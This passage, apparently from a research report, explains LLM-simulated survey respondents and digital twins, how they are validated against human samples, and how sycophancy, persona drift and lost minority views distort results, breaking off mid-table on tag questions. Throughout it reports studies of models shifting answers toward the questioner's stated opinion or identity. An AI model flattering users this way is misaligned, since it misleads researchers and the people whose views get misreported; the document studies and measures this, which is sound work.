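# Sycophancy, Persona Drift and the Loss of Minority Views in LLM-Simulated Survey Respondents

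## What a simulated respondent is and how it can misreport people

A simulated respondent is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, instructed to answer survey or interview questions as a described person would. The description, called the persona, may consist of an age, a job and a home town, or of a full interview transcript. A set of simulated respondents meant to represent a human population is called a silicon sample. Much of the appeal is that people have become hard to reach, while models are fast and cheap. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that roughly 0.5 to 2 percent of Americans complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts, though Verasight sells access to human panels.

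By 2026, companies were selling simulated respondents commercially. The start-up Simile raised $200 million in July at a valuation of $2 billion, according to Dina's *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers* (2026). In autumn 2025, the pharmacy company CVS Health had used 400,000 of Simile's artificial consumers to study how to get patients to take their medicine. YouGov (2026) promotes its own version, and Gallup has begun research on one. It is unclear how many working researchers use such panels. In a Qualtrics survey of 3,198 market researchers, 69% said they had used synthetic responses in the previous year, according to Research Live's *Researchers predict synthetic responses will dominate in coming years*. However, that figure comes from a 2025 report, and Qualtrics is itself developing such panels. Development Corporate, a consultancy, found almost no use of them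 in a May 2026 survey of 150 mostly in-house user-experience researchers.

Simulated answers have also appeared in the news as if people had given them. Tangermann's *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?* recounts how Axios cited findings from a firm called Aaru as the views of American adults, then had to add a note that Aaru simulates its respondents. Another pollster added 114 AI agents to 373 real respondents, making nearly a quarter of the sample simulated, according to *AI polls are fake polls*. By contrast, the Pew Research Center rules out using AI to create or model public opinion in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* (Deane, 2026).

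### From persona to answer

Suppose a city proposes to close its centre to cars and wants to know what residents think. The researcher writes a persona, adds the question and the permitted answers, and sends the whole text to the model. A short prompt of this kind might read:

> Answer as the resident described here. Age: 47. Gender: female. Home: outer suburb. Work: full time. Household: three people, one car. The city wants to close its centre to private cars. Are you in favour or against? Reply only "In favour" or "Against".

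The model returns a word or two, a script records it, and the researcher repeats this with the next persona until the sample is complete. The researcher then counts the answers to get the topline, the overall result for a question before any breakdown by group.

Real studies follow the same steps with longer personas. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 personas, each from one participant's recorded answers in the European Social Survey, with 500 participants from each of 28 countries. Every persona listed 31 attributes: the country, nine facts about the person's circumstances, and 21 ratings of personal values such as wealth, safety or tradition. Each persona then received 15 questions, for a total of 210,000 answers per model. The script matched all but 18 answers from one model and all but one from the other to a permitted option, so it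 was easy to get usable answers from the models.

Suchecki and Florès sent each question separately, with no record of the earlier ones. In an interview, the researcher continues a single conversation, so the model receives each new question together with everything both sides have said before. The persona stays at the top of this text, which grows longer with every exchange.

### Where the answer comes from

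A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, written p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). For the prompt above, a model might put 0.4 on "In favour" and 0.6 on "Against". If the provider exposes these probabilities, the researcher can read them. Otherwise, the model samples one token, meaning it draws the token at random according to its probabilities, and the researcher sees only that token. A setting called temperature controls the sampling. A low temperature concentrates the draws on the most likely tokens, and at zero the model always returns the most likely one.

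The temperature setting can greatly change the results. For a thousand personas like the suburban woman, ordinary sampling yields about 400 residents in favour, while temperature zero yields none from the same probabilities. Researchers cannot always choose this setting. Suchecki and Florès ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at zero, but OpenAI does not let users set the temperature of GPT-5-mini, the other model they tested.

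Developers usually train these models in two stages. The first produces a base model, which learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text and will continue an angry letter to the editor as readily as a planning report. Post-training then turns the base model into a helpful assistant, often using human ratings of its answers. Most models that researchers use for surveys have been through both stages. This can be a problem for survey work because training on ratings rewards answers that please the person who asked, and there is also evidence that it narrows the range of answers.

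### The first silicon samples

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2023) introduced the term "silicon sample". The paper used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, so we can infer little about current models from its numbers, but most of the field still relies on its reasoning.

Their starting point was that the people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of any country. A researcher can get round this by taking the mix of personas from a census or a good human survey, and asking the model only for the opinions. In symbols,

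P(answer) = Σ P(answer | b) × P(b),

where b is a type of persona and P(b) is the share of that type in the real population. The researcher supplies P(b) and the model supplies P(answer | b). If the model gets the second term wrong for some group, no care over the first will repair it, a condition that Argyle and colleagues stated themselves.

Argyle and colleagues tested the second term on data from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of US voters. For each participant, they wrote a first-person backstory that included details such as race, gender, age, ideology, party and church attendance. They ended it with an unfinished sentence about how the person had voted, and recorded the probabilities that GPT-3 gave to the two candidates' names. They counted a probability above one half for the Republican as a Republican vote. The tetrachoric correlation (a measure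 for pairs of yes-or-no variables) between simulated and reported votes was 0.90 for the 2012 election, 0.92 for 2016 and 0.94 for 2020. They called the underlying property algorithmic fidelity, the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model mirror those in human groups. They added that this did not mean a model could simulate a specific individual.

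Argyle and colleagues' breakdown shows how much the result depended on what the backstory contained. For strong partisans, the simulated vote matched the real one 97% of the time in all three elections. For pure independents, it matched 59%, 62% and 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Argyle and colleagues reasonably point out that independents are hard for anyone to predict, but for strong partisans, the backstory's mention of party seems to have already revealed most of the answer.

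*Synthetic replacements for human survey data* (Bisbee et al., 2024) found that ChatGPT's average opinions closely matched those of human respondents to the same election survey, but the spread of opinions and their relation to demographic traits did not. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, with a quick and a slow way of generating the sample, and both still diverged meaningfully from the human reference samples.

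### Demographic personas, digital twins and focus groups

The suburban woman in the prompt above is a demographic persona. She represents a category of people, and nobody expects her answer to match any particular resident's. A digital twin is a simulated respondent built from detailed data about one real individual, and it is meant to answer as that individual would. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) describes a well-known case, in which Park and colleagues gave models transcripts of interviews with Americans and then predicted the same people's answers to a personality test and a national social survey. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) presents twins as a response to the complaint that simpler personas lack variety. Across 19 studies that Suchecki and Florès cite, however, twins' answers correlated with those of the real individuals at only about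 0.2.

The boundary is not sharp, since the 31-attribute personas of Suchecki and Florès each describe one real person but hold far less information than an interview would. Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale's Digital Ethics Lab whom Karpas interviewed for *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (2026), sees a spectrum. At one end, the user asks a chatbot to invent a voter. In the middle, a synthetic population reproduces the statistical make-up of an electorate without copying anyone in it. At the other end is the digital twin, which is closest to a real person and raises the most legal problems.

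A simulated focus group can use personas of any of these kinds, but several of them take part in one conversation, and the model generates each reply with the earlier ones in its input. The first firm opinion may therefore influence everything that comes after it, whereas in a survey made of separate runs, one persona's answer cannot influence another's. Opinions differ on when political parties may use such groups, and Novelli's team has written guidelines on the question.

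### How the answers go wrong

Sycophancy means giving the answer the questioner seems to want instead of the one the persona would give. For example, an interviewer asks a simulated driver who takes a delivery van into the centre every morning, "People are really excited about the car-free centre, how about you?" The driver replies, "I'm excited too, it will make the city so much nicer."

Persona drift occurs when a simulated respondent gradually departs from its persona during a conversation. For example, a model playing a retired mechanic who left school at fifteen might begin an interview with short, grumpy answers. When the interviewer asks at question thirty, "Would you still shop in town?", it might reply, "There are several factors to weigh here, including accessibility, footfall and air quality."

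The loss of minority views is harder to see because it shows up only across the whole sample. Simulated respondents give minority answers less often than real people do. For example, ninety of a hundred suburban personas might say they are against closing the city centre to cars, when only sixty in a hundred of the city's real suburban residents are.

Each of those ninety answers is believable, so someone reading the transcripts one by one would find nothing wrong. The van driver and the mechanic, however, might well raise doubts.

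The invented city has two groups of residents, A and B. A might be people in the inner districts and B people further out.

| | Share of residents | Really in favour | In favour in the silicon sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70% | 70% | 95% |
| Group B | 30% | 40% | 10% |
| Whole city | 100% | 61% | 69.5% |

The topline is 8.5 points too high, which is poor but not absurd, while the group estimates are off by 25 and 30 points. In a city of 1,000 people, 210 members of group A oppose the plan and 120 members of group B support it, so 330 residents disagree with their own group's majority. The silicon sample contains only 65 such people. It makes each group look nearly unanimous, so a council that believed it would expect almost no opposition in the inner districts and almost no support outside them.

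Although the numbers above are invented, the pattern is real. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, written for the Pew Research Center, Smith (2026) reports that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to portray some answers as nearly universal. Suchecki and Florès call the underlying tendency over-determination, meaning that the model treats a persona's traits as more predictive of opinion than they are among real people.

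Survey methodologists distinguish variable error, which arises by chance, from systematic bias, which pushes results in the same direction each time. The errors described here are systematic. Chance alone would make a human poll of 1,000 residents miss the true 61% by up to about three points either way, and a larger poll would miss by less. Adding personas to the silicon sample also reduces chance variation, but its figures still settle around 95% and 10%.

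A systematic error need not be one of the three failures either. A model may not know that the city has since added a tram line to the plan, or it may lean slightly towards one side. In the study by Argyle and colleagues, GPT-3 underestimated support for Donald Trump in 2016, at 43.2% against 47.7% among human respondents, and overestimated it in 2020, at 47.2% against 41.2%. We cannot identify the cause from such gaps alone.

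To find the cause, the researcher has to change one thing at a time or look at the results for each group. If the answer changes when the interviewer's hint changes and the persona stays the same, the cause is sycophancy. If it changes when the same question is asked at the end of a long conversation instead of the beginning, persona drift is the more likely cause. In the city example, a question slanted in favour of the plan should have raised support in both groups, yet support in group B fell from 40% to 10%, so sycophancy cannot be the only cause. The loss of minority views is visible only within the groups, and the topline can mislead. If the silicon sample had put support at 82% in group A and 12% in group B, its figure for the whole city would have been exactly right, at 61%.

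## Choosing the human answers to compare against

The errors in the city example are visible only because it gives the true figures. In a real study, the researcher has to get those figures from people. Without them, the researcher can't tell whether a simulated result of 95% in favour among inner-district residents is correct or a gross exaggeration.

### The same question, put to people now

The best comparison is with answers to the same question from a recent sample of the population that the personas describe. The wording and answer options have to be identical, because otherwise the researcher cannot tell a failure of the model from an effect of the wording. Both samples also need the same weights, the multipliers that pollsters use to bring a sample into line with the census. For example, Verasight compared 1,500 simulated answers with 1,500 real ones after weighting both samples identically.

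The human sample has its own error. Suppose the city polls 1,000 residents, of whom 300 belong to group B. For a share p among n people, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

which gives 61% plus or minus 3 points for the whole city and 40% plus or minus 5.5 points for group B. A simulated 44% in group B would therefore be no evidence of a failure, whereas 10% plainly is.

Real margins are wider than this because weighting reduces precision. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) gives a margin of 1.4 points for a survey of 9,750 people, where the simple formula gives 1.0. A simple random sample about half the size would have the same margin. If weighting widened group B's margin by the same proportion, it would grow from 5.5 to almost 8 points.

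How people were recruited also matters. Anyone can sign up for an opt-in survey and get paid, while pollsters select the members of a probability panel at random. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) found that removing bogus respondents generally improved the data, but no single method did so reliably. AI makes this problem worse. Pew Research Center calculates that someone with five bot accounts, each taking 200 one-dollar surveys a day, could earn $30,000 a month from opt-in surveys, compared with about $22 from its own probability panel. If bots have answered the "human" survey, a simulation may score well because it agrees with another language model.

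### Questions the model may have seen before

Published surveys are free to use for comparison, but a close match may mean only that the model learned the published result from its training data. The General Social Survey and the World Values Survey, on which Chen, Zhu and Zheng built a benchmark for simulated respondents, are open to everyone, including the companies that collect training data.

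In Verasight's tests, digital twins came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, the error reached 12.8 points. The gap could mean that the model had already seen results for the familiar questions, but both are closely tied to party and would be easy to predict anyway.

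*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) makes a cleaner comparison using the default effect, people's tendency to stay with a preselected option. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic published experiment but failed to reproduce one in a newly designed experiment.

Asking new questions is the obvious way to avoid testing a model on human answers it has already seen. For Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, pollsters and market researchers submitted questions in December 2025. Verasight put the questions to 2,000 US adults and then had a model predict the same people's answers from their demographic traits. The researcher should also run the human survey after the model's training cutoff, switch off any web search, and keep the human results private until the simulation is finished.

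An election is a stricter test because nobody can have published the result in advance. Synthetic data for 14 Senate races in 2026 missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, while polling averages from the same day missed it by 6.4, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*. Verasight sells human surveys, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but anyone can check the vote counts.

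### Topline, group and individual accuracy

A simulation can be accurate at three levels. Its overall result can match the human one (the topline level), its result for each group can match that group's human result (the group level), and each simulated respondent can give the same answer as the real person it represents (the individual level). Researchers can check individual accuracy only if the personas describe real people who have also answered the question.

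Accuracy at one level is weak evidence of accuracy at the next. Morris, in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, found average topline errors of 4 to 23 points depending on the model, so even toplines can be unreliable. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* explains that where toplines were best, within four points of the human figures, group errors still averaged 10 points and reached 30 in the smallest groups. Part of this is error in the human sample. A group of 50 people has a margin of error of about 14 points, which could explain a 10-point gap but not a 30-point one.

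Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports that synthetic surveys using digital twins were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. An average over all groups would hide this, so the researcher needs to report results for each group separately, along with the number of people in each.

Many researchers want to know how opinions relate to traits such as age or income, which depends on group-level answers. According to the literature summary *AI-generated survey data*, the averages in the study by Bisbee and colleagues looked good, but 48% of the regression coefficients were wrong, and some had the opposite sign.

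### What a score on individuals is worth

Suppose a vendor reports that its digital twins predict individual residents' answers on the car-free centre with 67% accuracy. A researcher could get the same score without any model. In the human poll, most of group A is in favour and most of group B is against. Predicting "in favour" for everyone in group A is right 70% of the time, and predicting "against" for everyone in group B is right 60% of the time. Overall, this gives

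0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 60% = 67%.

This method is called a lookup baseline because it only looks up each person's group and returns the group's most common answer. Twins that score 67% add no information about individuals beyond their group membership. To keep the comparison fair, the researcher should work out the group majorities from one half of the human sample and test them on the other half.

The lookup baseline contains no minority views at all, and yet it is hard to beat:

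| Way of answering for the residents | Topline in favour | Individuals predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets their group's majority answer | 70% | 67% |
| The silicon sample, with 95% and 10% in favour | 69.5% | 65% |
| The correct share in each group, assigned at random | 61% | 56% |

The simulation in the last row produces exactly the right number of dissenters in both groups, but it has the lowest individual accuracy because it can't identify which respondents dissent. A developer who tunes a simulation for individual accuracy may therefore remove minority views. Individual accuracy is useful only alongside the results for each group.

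People's own inconsistency limits how accurate a digital twin can be. If a researcher asks the same people the same question two weeks later, some will answer differently, and a twin can't be expected to match people much better than they match themselves. Many studies therefore report relative accuracy, which is the twin's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. Toubia's *Twin-2K-500* describes a public data set for building digital twins, for which people answered some questions twice. According to Peng and colleagues, the creators' twins had an accuracy of 72% and a relative accuracy of 88%, which implies that people matched their own earlier answers about 82% of the time. Park and colleagues' interview-based agents reached a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey.

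These percentages make the twins look better than they are, because even the lookup baseline has a high relative accuracy. If 85% of the city's residents repeat their answer, the baseline, which is right 67% of the time, has a relative accuracy of 67/85, or 79%. Twins that are right 72% of the time have a relative accuracy of 85%. It is more informative to report how much of the gap between the baseline and human consistency the twins close, which here is 5 of 18 points, or 28%.

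However, a twin can match a person's answers more often than the person repeats them. If all residents have a usual answer and give it 92% of the time, two interviews with the same person will agree about 85% of the time, but a twin that always gave the usual answer would match an interview 92% of the time.

### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

For the topline and the groups, the researcher compares whole distributions of answers. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions:

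TVD = ½ Σ |hᵢ − sᵢ|,

where hᵢ is the share of people who chose option i and sᵢ is the share of simulated respondents who did. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap, and it equals the share of simulated answers that would have to change to reproduce the human result. It is never negative, so chance alone pushes it above zero. Two separate human samples of 300 people from group B would differ by about 0.03 on average.

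Total variation distance ignores the order of the options. Suppose the city asks for a rating from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour). One simulation wrongly moves 10% of the residents from 4 to 5, and another moves 10% from 1 to 5. Both have a total variation distance of 0.10 from the human answers, although the second records strong opponents as strong supporters.

The Wasserstein distance takes the order into account. It measures how many answers have to move and how far. On a scale with equal steps it is

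W = Σ |Hᵢ − Sᵢ|,

where Hᵢ and Sᵢ are the shares who chose option i or anything below it. The first simulation scores 0.10 and the second 0.40. The price is an assumption that all steps on the scale are equally large, which is doubtful if the step from "against" to "neutral" means more to people than the one from "in favour" to "strongly in favour". For a yes-or-no question, the two distances are the same.

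Both distances can be low even when the simulation loses the view of a small minority. If 4% of people choose an option and no simulated respondent does, the total variation distance may be only 0.04. Neither distance distinguishes simulated answers that are too alike from answers that have only shifted to one side.

The variance ratio measures uniformity directly. It is the variance of the simulated answers divided by the variance of the human ones, so a value below 1 means that the simulated respondents differ from each other too little. For a yes-or-no question, the variance is p(1 − p). In the city, the measures come out as follows:

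| | Whole city | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.085 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Variance ratio | 0.89 | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The ratio for the whole city is close to 1, at 0.89, even though the silicon sample has replaced disagreement within the groups with disagreement between them. The researcher therefore has to calculate the ratio within each group. Even the within-group ratio doesn't measure whether the answers are right. A simulation with 30% of group A in favour instead of 70% would have a variance ratio of 1.

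### The digital-twin mega-study

The largest test of digital twins so far is by Peng and colleagues, a Columbia-led team that includes Toubia. *Science Advances* has since published it, according to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*. The team ran 19 studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from algorithmic hiring to sharing misinformation, and preregistered the outcomes and main measures. The 1,784 participants had all contributed to Twin-2K-500, so the team already had their answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. It put each person's answers into a prompt for GPT-4.1, then asked the person and the twin the same new questions.

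The team also tested the model with only 14 demographic facts, the model with no persona, and random answers. Accuracy here means 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the answer scale. The correlation shows whether people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers.

| | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full persona | 0.748 | 0.197 |
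| Demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| No persona | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Twins given hundreds of extra answers were not significantly more accurate than twins given only 14 demographic facts, but the correlation was higher. Correlation can improve when accuracy doesn't, as Peng and colleagues show with two people who rate themselves 2 and 4 on a 7-point scale. Twins that answer 3 and 3 are off by one point each, and so are twins that answer 3 and 5, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order.

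Park and colleagues reported a much higher correlation for their agents, but they calculated it across questions for each person. A twin can score well on that measure by knowing which statements are generally popular. Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation across people for each question, which is what a researcher needs to find out who supports a policy.

The averages were inaccurate too, with an error of 0.35 of a human standard deviation, about what you would expect from asking eight to ten real people.

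Peng and colleagues then described five patterns of distortion in the errors. The first is insufficient individuation, where the twins stay too close to the model's default answers. The twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than the human answers in 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average they were closer to the answers the model gave without a persona than to the real people's answers. The second is stereotyping. The full twins' answers were even closer to those of twins built from demographic facts alone.

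The third, representation bias, is that the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, and moderate political views and religious attendance. The fourth is ideological bias. The twins expressed more trust in other people and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm than their human counterparts did. The fifth is hyper-rationality. The twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly and did not show two well-known biases in how people choose between products.

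Correlations were also lower on political questions and on questions where one answer was more socially desirable than the others. Both kinds of question are common in opinion polls.

Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on real answers to each question, using the same background information. Its correlation stayed below 0.29 even when it was trained on 650 people. The background data therefore partly limits how well any method can do, and the twins' correlation of 0.2 should be judged against something nearer 0.3 than 1. The twins matched the correlation of a conventional model trained on about 180 people, without needing any answers to the new question.

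In the study, the newer models GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not beat GPT-4.1, which reached the highest correlation, 0.232, at temperature zero. Models released since then might do better, but the study did not test them, nor did it test twins built from interviews.

### Checks to run before paying for a human sample

Intuition is a poor substitute for the human data. When Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mostly scholars and managers, to predict the results of five experiments, the range of their predictions included the human effect in all five but missed the twins' effect in three. A few simple checks can still expose a bad simulation early.

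Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, asked models to rate how harmful various claims were, answering as men, as women and as the average person. The average person's rating has to lie between those of men and women. Across four divisive topics, only 12 of the 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt tested met this condition for at least 80% of the claims. The test is harsh when the simulated men and women nearly agree, as they did for some models on abortion, because chance can then push the average outside the narrow gap between them.

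A second check compares the gaps between simulated groups with what a small survey or common sense would suggest. For example, men and women should agree that a circle is round but differ on claims about abortion. None of the nine models met both expectations.

Passing such checks is only weak evidence that a silicon sample is accurate. The one in the city example would pass the first check, since its overall figure lies between those of the two groups, but it is still wrong about both groups. The researcher can discover this only by comparing it with the poll of 1,000 residents, and can later use the same poll to correct the simulated results.

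## Testing for and reducing agreement with the questioner

The poll of 1,000 residents shows that the silicon sample overestimates support for the car-free centre by 8.5 points, but it does not show why. The simulated residents may be agreeing with whoever asks. "Agreeing" can mean at least four different behaviours, and a test that detects one can miss the others.

Sycophancy in the strict sense depends on the questioner's views. A simulated van driver supports the plan to close the city centre to cars when the interviewer supports it and opposes it when the interviewer opposes it. Acquiescence depends on the form of the question. The driver agrees that the city should close the centre to cars and, in a separate run, agrees that it should keep the centre open. Some simulated respondents praise any product or idea the researcher shows them, even if the interviewer has expressed no opinion.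 Social desirability bias means giving the answer that society approves of. A driver with this bias claims to cycle whenever possible, no matter who asks.

People also tend to agree with the questioner. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate that acquiescence affects human answers by around 10%. A simulated respondent should therefore agree without good reason about as often as people do, rather than never.

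### Why a simulated person agrees

Post-training is the main suspected cause of sycophancy. In one common form, human raters compare two answers to the same request, and the training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. If raters tend to prefer answers that support the user's opinion, the model learns to give such answers. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) cites earlier research that found this preference among raters.

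Some developers publish a copy of their model after each stage of training, so researchers can see when the agreement appears. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) tested four such series of models on everyday choices, such as a name for a cat. One test compared the question "Is Luna the better choice?" with the same question after "I've settled on Luna." Post-training increased the effect of the stated preference on agreement in all four series. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the effect rose from 19 to 42 percentage points at the stage that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This is consistent with the explanation that human raters were responsible, but does not prove it.

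Parikh tested assistants with no persona in the prompt. A persona does not undo the training, because it is only text at the top of the input, and the same model that was trained to please users continues that text. The most direct evidence comes from Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They had 13 models comment on short, neutral news reports about political issues. Three models, two of them from the same 13, scored the comments from −10 (left) to +10 (right). The researchers then added the user's opinion, a description of the user's political group, or both. Five of the models also repeated the task with a political persona of their own.

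Giving a model a persona clearly changed its political position, but had almost no effect on how far the user could shift that position. Whether the model had a persona explained at most 1.3% of the variation in the size of these shifts. A conservative persona therefore starts further to the right, but shifts about as much as the plain assistant does. The scores are rough, since they correlated at only 0.63 with human ratings, and the models were commenting on the news, which is not the same as answering a survey.

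Shah and colleagues found that personas can make a model less agreeable. They gave 13 small models 275 personas and 4,950 prompts in which a user states an opinion and asks for agreement. In nine of the models, more agreeable personas agreed more often, with correlations of up to 0.87, but the average persona agreed less than the plain assistant. On a scale where 1 means agreeing every time, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.36 as an assistant and 0.05 on average with a persona.

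These results are compatible with those of Fu and colleagues, because a grumpy persona may disagree with most things and still move towards the interviewer's view when the interviewer takes a side. Less agreement is also not necessarily more realistic. Shah and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and it seems unlikely that 275 varied people would reject almost every opinion put to them.

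Social desirability bias may have a separate cause. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, attribute it largely to developers' efforts to stop models from repeating prejudices. Avoiding prejudiced statements is good in an assistant, but a simulated respondent that never makes them cannot represent people who hold those prejudices.

### Asking the question both ways round

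To test for acquiescence, the researcher asks about a statement and its reverse. In the city survey, half of the human sample reads "The city should close its centre to private cars" and the other half reads "The city should keep its centre open to private cars." Each simulated resident can answer both versions, because nothing carries over from one run to the next.

| | Agree with the proposal | Agree with its reverse | Sum | Balanced estimate of support |
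|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human residents | 64% | 42% | 106 | 61% |
| Simulated residents | 77% | 38% | 115 | 69.5% |

If everyone had a view and answered consistently, the two shares would add up to 100%. The human shares add up to 106%, so people say yes a little too often. The simulated shares add up to 115%, 9 points higher.

The balanced estimate combines agreement with the proposal and disagreement with its reverse. If a is the share that agrees with the proposal and r the share that agrees with the reverse, it is

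(a + (100 − r)) / 2.

For the simulated residents, this gives (77 + 62)/2 = 69.5%. If a bias towards "yes" is equally strong for both statements, it raises a and r by the same amount and cancels out.

A researcher who used only the first statement would see a 13-point gap between simulated and human support. The extra yes-saying accounts for 4.5 points, half of the 9-point excess. The other 8.5 points remain after balancing, so they must have another cause.

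The excess also needs a margin of error. With 500 people and 1,000 simulated residents answering each statement, chance alone could move it by about 7 points either way. An excess of 9 points is therefore probably real, but one of 4 could easily be due to chance.

The second statement must truly reverse the first. Chapala and colleagues tried to reverse a question about families in which the man goes out to work and the woman looks after the home. Their new version asked about couples who share both tasks, which is a different subject. All three models' answers moved further from the human ones.

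Psychologists have long used the same method in personality tests, where some items describe a trait and others its opposite. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) reversed the scores of the opposite items and compared the averages of the two kinds. Someone who chose "agree" for everything on a five-point scale would have a difference of 4. The average for people was close to zero, but GPT-4 scored 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5. These are old models, but *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about 56 models. Their apparent personalities depended heavily on whether the items described a trait or its opposite. The difference hardly changed when the analysis left out reversed items containing negations such as "not", so those words did not explain it.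 Both studies tested the model's own personality, so they do not show how much acquiescence remains when the model plays a particular person.

### Do models say no instead?

Braun came to the opposite conclusion, that models lean towards the word "no", whatever it means. Braun asked five models, without personas, 37,975 variations of questions about legal texts. For example, a neutral question asked whether a contract clause was "valid" or "void". Other versions asked whether the clause was valid, or whether the model agreed or disagreed that it was. In English, changing the neutral question to a plain yes-or-no question increased the answers equivalent to "void" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

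Braun's own counts cast doubt on this. In the neutral question, the option that later became "yes" always came first. If a model favours the first option, it will choose it too often in the neutral version, and the yes-or-no version will seem to show a lean towards "no" by comparison.

Comparing "Do you agree?" with "Do you disagree?" is fairer, because the "yes" answers to both questions should add up to 100%, as in the city example. In Braun's English data, four of the five models leaned towards "yes" by this measure, with totals between 120% and 130%, while GPT-4o hardly leaned at all, with a total of 98%. However, the double negative in "Do you disagree?" may have confused the models, and all the questions had correct answers, unlike most questions in an opinion survey.

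Braun's study is therefore weak evidence that models generally lean towards "no", but a good reason not to assume that they all lean towards "yes". In the logic problems of *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), some models strongly favoured "yes" and others "no". Subtracting a standard amount from the agreement figures would therefore make some models' results worse. Researchers have to measure the lean of the model they are using, with the personas and language of their actual study.

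### The order and labels of the answers

A model may also choose an answer because of its position in the list or the letter next to it. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that all the models they tested substantially preferred the option labelled "A", and that small models did so especially strongly. Reversing the two answers to a question about sex made GPT-2 appear to represent a population with far too many women.

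In the city example, the researcher can list "In favour" first in a random half of the runs and "Against" first in the other half. If support is 74% when "In favour" comes first and 65% when it comes second, the order effect is 9 points and the average is 69.5%. The researcher also has to vary which letter labels each option, to separate the effect of position from the effect of the letter. This makes four versions of the question, but running them takes little compute because each answer is only one word long.

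Survey methodologists have measured order effects in people for decades, but their corrections do not transfer to models. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja et al., 2023) compared nine models' answers to 2,578 pairs of original and altered questions and found that the models generally did not react to the changes as people do. Training on human ratings made models less sensitive to changes known to bias people, but more sensitive to changes that should make no difference.

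### Interviewers who take sides

A test for sycophancy in the strict sense needs a questioner who expresses an opinion, and none of these tests has one. The researcher can keep the persona and the question the same and change only what the interviewer says beforehand. One version is neutral, one begins "I think closing the centre is a great idea", and one begins "I think closing the centre is a terrible idea." Support for closure after the favourable opening minus support after the unfavourable one shows how far the interviewer's view moves the answers.

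A shift towards the interviewer's opinion is not always sycophancy, because hearing that somebody dislikes a plan can be a reason to suspect that something is wrong with it. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a condition in which the same opinion comes from a third party, and compares the two shifts to measure how much depends on whose opinion it is. Suppose simulated support is 80% with a favourable interviewer and 60% with a hostile one, but 73% and 66% when the interviewer reports a neighbour's opinion instead. The shift is 20 points for the interviewer's opinion and 7 for the neighbour's, so 13 points are due to the opinion being the interviewer's own. *BASIL* tested assistants on tasks such as moral judgements and found clear evidence of this extra shift.

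Models differ widely in how they react to a stated opinion. Fu and colleagues found that the gap between the effects of right-wing and left-wing opinions was 10.3 points for Llama 3.3 70B but only 1.1 for Qwen3 32B. Kimi K2.5 moved in the opposite direction, by 5.2 points. Testing only stated opinions would have made Kimi look immune to sycophancy, but descriptions of the user's political group moved it 15.8 points towards the views it associated with that group. Across the 13 models, those most influenced by a stated opinion tended to be the least influenced by group membership. A complete test for simulated residents therefore includes interviewers who mention an affiliation without giving an opinion, such as one who says only "I work for the local cycling association" and another who says the same of the motorists' club.

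### Tag questions

Tag questions such as "Closing the centre is a good idea, right?" can easily suggest the desired answer. Parikh tested them on 106 models, asking about each of 20 decisions in three ways. The models had to reply "yes" or "no", and Parikh tested both options of every decision so that a preference for one would cancel out. The table shows how often the models agreed on average.

| Neutral question | Neutral | With "right?" | With "maybe?" |
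|---|---|---|---|
| Is Luna the better choice? | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| Luna or Willow: is Luna the better choice? | 31% | 29% | 59% |
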